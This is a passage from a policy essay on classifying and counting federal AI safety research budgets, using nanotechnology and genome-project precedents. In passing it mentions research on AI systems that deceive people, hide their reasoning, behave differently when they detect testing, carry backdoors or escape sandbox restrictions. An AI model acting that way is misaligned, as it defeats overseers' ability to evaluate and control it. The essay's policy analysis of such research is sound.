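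### Research that makes AI safer and more useful

Like nanotechnology drug studies, robustness research can serve safety and effectiveness at once, but in robustness research the two are even harder to separate. If engineers train a drone's vision system to recognise vehicles in fog, the drone becomes less likely to hit an ambulance and more likely to hit its target, and there may be no separate experiment for each result.

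The government's stated reasons for funding this research make it harder to classify. The Action Plan, as quoted by Breaking Defense, argues for interpretability on the grounds that unpredictable models are difficult to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. NSF writes that AI Forge is based on the hypothesis that research in its three fields can speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. People outside government make similar arguments. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends more investment in interpretability and a preference for interpretable AI in federal purchasing.

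If an official went by the funder's purpose, much of this research might not count as safety research. GAO instead read project abstracts and grant applications, which are closer to the researcher's purpose. That seems the better test, because a scientist studying whether a model hides its real reasons is doing the same work whoever pays for it. But researchers write applications to suit the funder. The same team would have reason to emphasise military usefulness when applying to AI Forge and the danger of AI when applying to a charity concerned with AI risk.

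The research challenges in DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) show how the rule would apply to a real programme. These four come from the sections on interpretability and control, and the classifications are judgements based on the descriptions.

| Challenge | What researchers would do | Is the main aim to reduce a risk from AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Secure sandboxing | Contain AI agents on the assumption that they may not be trustworthy | Yes |
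| Analysis of long-horizon failures | Find out why a system went wrong after many steps | Probably, though it would also help ordinary debugging |
| AI provenance | Record where every part of a system came from, including code written by other AI systems | Unclear, since a main goal is to deploy systems quickly and with confidence |
| Evaluation of AI for scientific discovery | Check the results of AI systems that carry out research | Mostly no, since the challenge seeks to advance these systems and speed up discovery |

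DARPA lists the last of these under interpretability. An agency that counted everything under that heading as safety research would include work meant to produce better AI scientists. Checking their results has some value for safety, because people may act on a wrong answer, but by that standard nearly all quality control would count as safety research.

Another approach would be to classify research by its effects instead of its purpose. *Safetywashing* (2024) offers some evidence on whether this could work. It compared dozens of chat models' scores on common safety benchmarks with their general capabilities and the computing used to train them. Many of the safety scores were highly correlated with capability. Safety scores can rise with capability even if no one is working on safety. For example, a larger model may do better on a benchmark that counts how often it repeats popular misconceptions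 simply because it knows more facts.

The finding is a reason not to treat a better score as proof that safety research succeeded. It is weaker evidence that safety research makes models more capable, because the correlation could come entirely from larger models doing better on both kinds of test. Showing that safety research raises capability would require measuring a model's capabilities before and after applying a safety technique. The study is more than two years old, and newer models and tests may give different results. *Safetywashing* also points out that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good.

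Classifying by effects would also be impractical. Officials have to report a project's funding before they know what it achieved, and a strict rule based on effects would exclude a method that made AI agents safer if it also made them work better. Purpose is easier to judge from a grant application. Evidence about effects would be more useful later, for judging whether spending reported as safety research led to progress that would not have happened anyway.

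### Tests and measurements

AI evaluations are hard to classify because researchers need them to find out whether a system is dangerous, but companies also need them to check the quality of their products. They have much the same role as NIST's measurements of nanomaterials, which helped safety research but didn't count as part of it.

Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* cites an example from the researcher Sayash Kapoor. Older tests of an AI agent checked only the final outcome, such as whether it had booked a flight. A test that follows every step might show that the agent reached the right outcome by doing something it shouldn't have. The same test would also show a travel company where its agent wastes time.

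The NITRD supplement describes benchmarks mainly as a way to spur AI development and ensure that AI is "widely adopted, effective, and aligned with national priorities". NIST has also set up a consortium on AI measurement that focuses on innovation and adoption. Based on their stated aims, most of these activities would not count toward the safety total.

A narrower set of tests would count as safety research. DARPA wants evaluations that still work when an agent has learned that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result, a problem that comes from the AI itself. Tests of whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack would also count, because they measure a capability in order to understand a risk. An official would need to know what question a test was meant to answer, and a project title such as "benchmarks for AI agents" doesn't show that.

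Evaluations of foreign models are harder to classify. In April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. The Commerce Department asks the centre to look for backdoors, covert malicious behaviour and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, and a hidden backdoor is clearly a risk. But an evaluation can also show how capable a competitor's model is, and one report may well cover both risks and capabilities.

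### Large institutes with one safety theme

The nearest AI equivalent of NSF's nanotechnology centres is the National AI Research Institutes, university groups that NSF leads and several other agencies help to fund. The 2025 request for them was $72.3 million. NITRD's table divides this by agency, including $4 million from the Department of Agriculture, but doesn't show what any institute would study.

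If a tenth of the institutes' work concerned risks from AI, counting only that share would add about $7 million to a safety total, a little less than CAISI's annual budget. If officials had to put each institute entirely in one category, as NIH did with individual nanotechnology projects, the institutes would probably add nothing, because safety would seldom be an institute's main subject. Officials using a looser standard could count the full budget of every institute with a safety theme, adding tens of millions of dollars.

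Someone at each institute would have to work out how staff spend their time to report accurately what fraction of a project is safety research. A principal investigator who wants to please a funder may round that fraction up.

### Organisations with safety in their name

CAISI now guards against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and helps the United States dominate international AI standards, tasks that may be worthwhile but are not research on risk. An official might still count CAISI's whole budget as safety research, as NIOSH did with its nanotechnology money, because the centre began as the AI Safety Institute.

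The centre's name is an unreliable guide. NIST now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and describes its job in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* as "harnessing and securing" commercial systems. Someone who classified spending by name would have counted the organisation's whole budget as safety research when it was the AI Safety Institute and none of it after it was first renamed, whatever its staff were doing.

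Almeida's headline describes all $55 million that NIST received for AI as money for "AI safety standards and research". Only $10 million of that was for CAISI, and the other $45 million was for NIST's AI research generally. NIST requested $54.1 million for AI in the NITRD tables, so the $55 million is probably close to everything NIST spends on AI, including projects such as the evacuation model.

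A whole government budget can acquire a label in the same way. The 2024 progress report *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence R&D* covered AI research across the government, for which the request at the time was $3.1 billion (ExecutiveGov, 2024). Nobody claimed that all of it was safety research, but "trustworthy" is close enough in meaning to "safe" that a keyword search could produce a very large total. The word "resilient" creates the same problem. NIST plans to spend up to $70 million over five years on an AI for Resilient Manufacturing Institute, which concerns factories and supply chains. That could average $14 million a year, more than CAISI receives.

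Some agencies already report all their work under a single heading in the AI tables. FDA put its entire NITRD budget, $86.3 million in 2024, in the AI category. NIOSH reported $11.6 million of AI research that year and $10.6 million for 2025, though the 2026 request includes none. If NIOSH treated AI as it had treated nanotechnology, it would count all of its AI research as AI safety research, including any project that used AI to spot hazards that AI did not cause.

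An outside check would depend on published information, as Maynard's count of nanotechnology projects did. Head Topics reports that the renamed centre has stopped publishing its research while it lacks a permanent leader. All of its $10 million might be going to safety research, but outsiders would have much less evidence to judge this.

### An invented portfolio

The table below applies three rules to a $1,000 million portfolio of invented projects and amounts. The strict column assumes that the deception, interpretability and evaluation work mainly aims to study or reduce risk.

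| Project | Cost | Strict primary-purpose rule | The same rule with apportioning | Any relevance to safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studies of whether AI systems deceive people | $10m | $10m | $10m | $10m |
| Interpretability | $15m | $15m | $15m | $15m |
| An institute that evaluates dangerous behaviour | $10m | $10m | $10m | $10m |
| Robust vision for defence | $40m | $0 | $0 | $40m |
| AI for cyber defence | $60m | $0 | $0 | $60m |
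| A university centre that spends a tenth on safety | $50m | $0 | $5m | $50m |
| All other AI research | $815m | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Total counted as safety | | $35m | $40m | $185m |
| Safety share | | 3.5% | 4.0% | 18.5% |

The share is more than five times as large under the loosest rule as under the strictest. The three projects that cause the difference are also the largest on the list. This is probably realistic, because defence systems and big university centres tend to cost more than a study of deception.

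Apportioning adds only half a percentage point here, but it gives officials more freedom. If staff decided that a quarter of the vision project was about preventing accidents, the share would rise from 4.0 to 5.0 percent. If the university centre then claimed that a third of its work was on safety instead of a tenth, the share would reach nearly 6.2 percent. A reviewer could easily reject a claim that the whole vision project was safety research, but would find it much harder to show that the right fraction was a tenth and not a quarter.

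The share under the strict rule depends on different decisions. An official who thought the interpretability work was mainly meant to speed up adoption would exclude it, and the share would fall to 2.0 percent. If slightly more than half of the evaluation institute's work turned out to be general benchmarking, the institute would drop out too, leaving only the $10 million for deception studies, or 1.0 percent.

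The safety share also depends on which total is used. In the 2026 request, 65 percent of federal AI money is in the AI category. If the invented portfolio had the same split, and all $35 million of its strict safety research was in the AI category, the safety share would be 3.5 percent of all AI research but 5.4 percent of the AI category.

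## Should AI safety research get a category, a fixed share or neither?

The evidence from nanotechnology and genetics supports publishing a list of AI projects, with their budgets, before anyone commits to a fixed percentage. Adding a reporting category at the same time would cost little, though it probably wouldn't raise spending. A share fixed by law could work inside one grant programme with one manager, but across the whole government it would give agencies a strong reason to relabel their research instead of changing it.

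### A reporting category

OMB could add a safety line to the tables of federal AI spending and ask agencies to report, under the primary-purpose rule, projects that mainly study or reduce risks from AI. The main advantage is low cost, because agencies already report their AI spending every year and would need a definition and some staff time but no new law. Congress would also learn which agencies fund the work, as it did with nanotechnology.

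The main weakness of a category is that it does not move money. In 2008 Maynard asked the House committee for a way to pass money to agencies with a duty to protect the public, such as FDA and the Consumer Product Safety Commission, neither of which had a listed budget for nanotechnology safety research. Nobody created such a mechanism, and safety's share of the nanotechnology budget fell by more than half after 2014.

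A budget heading named after a technology can also distract people from the technology's specific hazards. The World Economic Forum (2017), drawing lessons from nanotechnology for newer fields such as AI, quoted a Greenpeace campaigner who wished his side had spent less time on the "ology" and more on working out what was dangerous. "We probably lost ten years because of this," he said. A single budget line for AI safety could combine studies of chatbots that mislead patients, robots that injure workers and software agents that break into computers. Separate lines for each kind of hazard would address part of his complaint but would require more classification.

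### A share fixed by law

Congress could instead require agencies to spend a minimum percentage of their AI budgets on safety. The genome programme is good evidence that a fixed share keeps a subject funded for a long time. NHGRI was still spending a little over 5 percent of its outside research budget on ELSI in 2021, three decades after Watson's promise. The Netherlands Genomics Initiative followed in 2004, allocating 5 percent of its budget to the social side of genomics, according to Dolan and colleagues. Part of that money paid for a centre that housed about 50 research projects.

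The base for a fixed percentage is hard to define for AI, so the table applies 5 percent to four possible bases. The last row adds the $5 billion for AI in science that, according to Scientific American (2026), the White House plans to draw from NSF, NASA and other agencies. It assumes that none of this money is already in the request.

| What counts as AI spending | Total | 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
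| The AI category alone, 2026 request | $1,834m | $92m |
| All reported AI research, 2026 request | $2,823m | $141m |
| All reported AI research, 2025 estimate | $4,191m | $210m |
| The 2026 request plus the $5 billion pledge | $7,823m | $391m |

A law that specified only "5 percent of AI research" would let agencies choose among minimums that differ more than fourfold.

Even the $141 million would be a large, sudden increase for a field whose main federal testing centre receives $10 million a year. *Expert Survey* (2025), a study of priorities in AI reliability and security research, recommends starting in the first two years with independent tests of dangerous capabilities and similar work, for less than $10 million. It leaves the costlier work on secure infrastructure for years two to five. If that is roughly right, a new set-aside should start low and rise, as NIH's did from 3 to 5 percent.

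A set-aside also needs someone in charge of the total, which is a reason to try one in a single programme first. A March 2026 bill would do this for a different purpose, reserving at least 10 percent of National AI Research Institutes funding for historically Black colleges and universities, or groups they lead, according to Congress.wiki's summary, *HBCU AI Research Leadership Act* (2026). On the 2025 request of $72.3 million, that would be about $7 million. The law already defines which institutions qualify, so relabelling an institution would not help meet the quota. A safety set-aside of the same size would need a definition of safety, and programme staff would have to apply it to each proposal.

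The people who run a set-aside may also be the people its research criticises. The philosopher Philip Kitcher objected that placing ELSI inside the genome project ruled out truly independent criticism, and that its researchers paid too little attention to steering the science. *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument*, which reports his objection, proposes a 5 percent share for research on deliberately altering the climate, provided the money goes to independent work. Congress could do something similar for AI by giving the money to a body that does not build or promote AI. H.R. 6402, a December 2025 bill in the U.S. Congress, would move in that direction by putting the National Academy of Sciences in charge of a grant programme for safe AI models and research.

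### A public list with grades

Under this design, agencies would publish every AI project with its abstract and yearly budget. Reviewers would grade each project by how directly it concerned risk. Anyone could then choose which grades to count and calculate those projects' share of the total budget.

The strongest argument for a public list of projects is the dispute over nanotechnology's safety share in 2006. Estimates ranged from 1 to 5 percent, and nobody could settle the question from the published totals. Maynard thought any assessment "worthless" without public data on each project. A list also lets readers see gaps that a total can't show, such as the lack of research on nanoparticles in the stomach. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, used the inventory that Maynard's project had compiled as the basis of an international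 database, with grades and funding, which it planned to launch in June 2008.

Grading takes work, however, and in 2008 the government left it to Maynard's group. If agencies grade their own projects, the list is more detailed than a reporting category but has the same weakness. It seems better for agencies to supply abstracts and budgets and for outsiders to grade the projects, since outsiders who disagree can at least compare their reasons.

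Secrecy would be an added problem for AI. Defence agencies pay for some of the most relevant research and will not describe all of it, and a detailed account of how to make a model reveal dangerous information could help people misuse it. Agencies could publish the budget and a general grade for such projects and leave out the abstract, though outsiders would have to trust those grades.

A list also doesn't oblige anyone to act. With one, Congress would have learned earlier that safety spending was falling after 2014, but it could already see the decline in the reported totals.

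### Safety built into every project

Some people would make safety part of every researcher's job, as Congress's 2003 nanotechnology law encouraged, instead of giving it a separate budget line. The best reason is that the people who design a system can change it most easily before they build it.

An AI grant programme at one American university has tried a version of this. Before receiving money, researchers had to describe the risks their project posed to society and commit to ways of reducing them, and a panel of academics from several fields worked with them on the statement. *Ethics and society review* (2022) reports that, in surveys and interviews after the first year, all the researchers who responded were willing to go through the process again, and 58 percent thought it had influenced their project's design. The sample was small, so the true figure could plausibly lie between 37 and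 77 percent. The respondents also depended on the programme for money. Still, a change in more than a third of designs would justify the few meetings the process required.

Japan's Moonshot programme, which the Cabinet Office leads, requires some applicants to make ELSI part of the research design, according to *Achieving bottom-up ethical, legal, and societal implications and responsible research and innovation*. Building safety into research doesn't rule out a separate budget for it. *The expanding global genomics landscape* reports that some national genomics programmes reserve money for ELSI and also build it into their other work.

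By itself, though, the built-in approach leaves Congress with no separate safety spending to count. It also neglects risks that no single project causes. No one sequencing laboratory caused discrimination by insurers, so none would have studied it unless someone paid for a separate project. The same probably applies to AI. A team that trains a medical model can test it for errors, but it has little reason to study what happens when thousands of AI agents from different companies interact.

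Officials would also need to agree on what researchers should do. *What's Economics Got to Do with It?* looks at the European version of ELSI, which researchers in Dutch laboratories now apply to AI. The label has existed since the 1990s, but the article finds that the work still has little agreed method.

### Why relabelling is cheaper than research

Suppose an agency spends $200 million a year on AI, including $6 million on safety, and Congress then requires it to spend 5 percent on safety. The agency is $4 million short. It can move $4 million from other AI projects into new safety grants, which means disappointing some researchers, writing a call for proposals and waiting perhaps a year. It can reclassify an existing $4 million project on testing AI software as safety research. It can also stop counting $80 million of older computing work as AI, which cuts the total to $120 million, so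 that the existing $6 million is 5 percent.

All three choices satisfy the law, but only the new grants add any safety research. The other two take a few hours of staff time, and a manager who believes in the agency's existing projects might see those options as responsible. Competition makes this worse, because an agency that honestly reports 3 percent looks careless beside one that relabels and is praised for its 5 percent.

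Neither case contains a proven example of officials relabelling projects to hit a target. The closest is the 2016 nanotechnology budget request, in which officials claimed "over 10%" for safety by counting work in other categories, after environmental and industry groups had asked for 10 percent. This may be a coincidence, but one would expect an agency to respond to a popular target this way. NSF also counted nanotechnology projects too broadly, but it had no target to meet when it did so.

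When a set-aside pays for grants through its own call, as ELSI does, applicants become the ones tempted to relabel their work to fit the call's terms. The choice of terms also matters for another reason. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) argues that calls for "technical" safety research, such as OpenAI's Superalignment grants and the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, discourage studies of how people behave with AI before anyone writes a proposal. A computational paper can cost under $1,000, while a rigorous study of people using AI can cost hundreds of thousands. An agency could therefore fill a quota in dollars with a few large human studies, or a quota in projects with many inexpensive papers, and either quota would be a poor measure of which risks the research covered.

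A minimum in dollars would remove the temptation to shrink the total, but inflation would erode it.

### Safeguards against bad counting

The table lists the safeguards that the two cases support and how far anyone tried them.

| Safeguard | Why the cases support it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Written examples of borderline projects | Water filters and clean-up work caused much of the error in the 2006 total | Only recommended, as part of GAO's call for clearer guidance |
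| One rule for apportioning | NSF split projects between categories and NIH did not | Agencies each made their own rule |
| Publication of every project with its budget | Readers could check GAO against Maynard, but only because he had looked up the budgets | Officials published a list once, in 2008, without budgets |
| Outside audit | GAO questioned about a sixth of the money both times | Tried twice in nanotechnology, apparently never for ELSI |
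| Fixed definition, with a bridge year when it changes | Nobody can compare today's "responsible development" exactly with the old safety category | Apparently not tried in either programme |
| A legal way out of the quota | Weak proposals could otherwise fill a minimum | In the genome law since 1993 |

Written examples would have taken the least work of these. OMB would have needed perhaps two pages to explain, for instance, that testing whether an AI agent can escape its restrictions counts as AI safety research and that using AI to detect computer intrusions does not.

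In a bridge year, an agency reports the same year's spending under both the old and the new definition. Suppose an agency reports $50 million of safety research for 2027 under the old definition and $65 million under the new one. If it then reports $68 million for 2028 under the new definition, readers can tell that $15 million of the apparent $18 million increase came from the change in definition. The drawback is that staff must classify one year's projects twice.

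Audits found the errors, but the agencies repeated them, so audits should probably come with a rule requiring agencies to correct the next table. Listing every project publicly would help most, because outsiders could then check the classifications every year instead of waiting for auditors.

### Who has suggested copying the two programmes

People who write about AI now often cite the genome programme as an example. *Privacy Emphasized in White House AI Budget Request* (2019), from the privacy campaign group EPIC, contrasted the unclear funding for privacy and ethics in the AI budget with the $18 million a year that it said the genome project had set aside in 1989. That figure is far too high for the early years. NIH spent $1.57 million on ELSI in 1990, and the Department of Energy spent about $18 million on it in the whole decade.

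Coral (2024), in *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration* (Stanford Social Innovation Review), recommends the genome project as a model of international cooperation for AI and thinks comparing AI to nuclear weapons is harmful. She cites the ELSI programme as evidence that governments can address ethical concerns while developing a technology, and says it received 5 percent of the project's budget. The two American agencies together spent closer to 3.6 percent in the 1990s. Coral is mainly interested in sharing AI's benefits and warns against focusing only on risk.

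The most direct proposal came from the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who argued in *Science* in 2025 that AI should have its own ELSI. Brigitte Nerlich's blog post *Participation at the core* (Making Science Public, 2025) lists Nelson's four principles as ethical research integrated with the science, sustained funding, community engagement and rigorous evidence. As Nerlich reports them, none sets a fixed share of funding. Nelson's examples of harm include misguided therapy chatbots and wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors.

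Nerlich is sympathetic but doubts that the method transfers easily. Genome researchers could explain DNA to the public as a code, whereas many decisions about what an AI system should aim for are expressed in mathematics that few people can follow. She also cites private companies' control of AI and the speed of its development. She proposes new kinds of participation, including a role for people who can translate between engineers and the public.

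Nanotechnology has had fewer admirers. Maynard and Sean Dudley apply its lessons to AI in The Conversation's *Navigating the risks and benefits of AI*. They emphasise involving people from outside the field "early and often", a very different proposal from the 10 percent minimum for safety research that Maynard had asked Congress for in 2008. He had some success at first. That April he praised the draft bill for requiring a coordinator to ensure that safety research got at least that share, but the version the House passed in June had no minimum.

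Scholars of ELSI disagree about the model. *From reading to writing genomes* observes that, "like it or not", funders in America and elsewhere now use it as a template. *Invigorating ELSI* (2025) calls ELSI's effect on policy controversial after 35 years and suggests improvements.

Recent proposals in Congress have mostly named subjects for research. Senate text in the Congressional Record (2025) would have DARPA identify and start work on better ways to evaluate AI models, including methods to look inside them and detect hidden behaviour. Naming a subject makes research on it more likely, but a small project would satisfy such an instruction as well as a large one.

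### Where the comparison with AI is weak

RAND, a policy research organisation, observes that people already use comparisons to justify ways of governing AI, and its own study compares AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering. For budgets, the biggest difference between AI and either nanotechnology or the genome project is who pays. Federal agencies paid for most of the American genome project and could decide what its researchers did. Stanford HAI (2024) put private investment in American AI companies since 2013 at more than $300 billion. That averages over $25 billion a year, at least six times the $3.9 billion that federal agencies reported for AI research in 2024. The comparison is loose because companies also spend investors' money on things other than research, but a federal safety share would leave most AI development untouched.

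In his 2008 testimony, Maynard proposed a partial remedy in which government and industry would pool money for nanotechnology safety research, but companies would have no say in choosing or judging the projects. His model was the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution. An AI version would bring in private money and could publish its results, though companies would still decide how much to give.

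Another possibility is a fixed share of the computing power that companies use to build AI. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models how to divide computing power among safety research, progress on the AI system and paying customers. Safety research can delay the finished system, and the model counts the services customers lose as a result. Because nobody knows how dangerous the system will be, the paper looks for the fixed rule that minimizes worst-case regret, the largest possible gap between the rule's result and the best result achievable with full information. The model assumes that safety learning depends on the share of computing power, not the amount. That seems doubtful for public budgets, since a study of whether a model deceives people costs much the same whether it takes up 1 percent of an agency's budget or 10. The assumption would make more sense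 if safety researchers had to experiment on systems as large as the ones their colleagues were building.

People also agree less about AI's risks than about toxicity. Toxicologists disagreed about which particles to test first, but they shared a method of exposing cells or animals to a dose and looking for damage. The harms that worried Nelson have little in common with the Senate text's concern about hidden behaviours that could undermine a military mission, and a 5 percent share would make the two compete for funding. *A+AI* (2024) quotes critics of a large emergency research project on AI, who argued that ten thousand researchers would have "ten thousand different ideas" of what safety means. It also reports the opposite view, that investment in protecting humanity should be comparable to investment in advancing AI, which resembles Duster's 50:50 split for genetics.

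The *Expert Survey* gives some reason for optimism, since 52 of its 53 respondents identified at least one line of research as both important and tractable. But they did not have to pick the same one, and specialists in AI reliability are more likely than most people to think the subject worth funding. The survey is therefore better evidence that an agency could find worthwhile research to fund than that it could agree on a definition.

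Safety and capability research also share methods in AI, so safety work is harder to classify there than in genomics or nanotechnology. A study of insurance law does not help anyone sequence DNA, and a toxicity test does not make a nanotube stronger, but interpretability research might help engineers build a more powerful model. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) advises funders to ask whether safety research might cause harm, and cites work on how efforts to make AI follow human intentions could increase large-scale risks. A rising safety share would therefore be hard to interpret even if every project met the primary-purpose rule.

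Finally, budget tables report actual spending about two years late, when the AI systems that an agency studied might no longer be in use. Agencies could cut that delay to weeks by posting each grant to a public list when they sign it.
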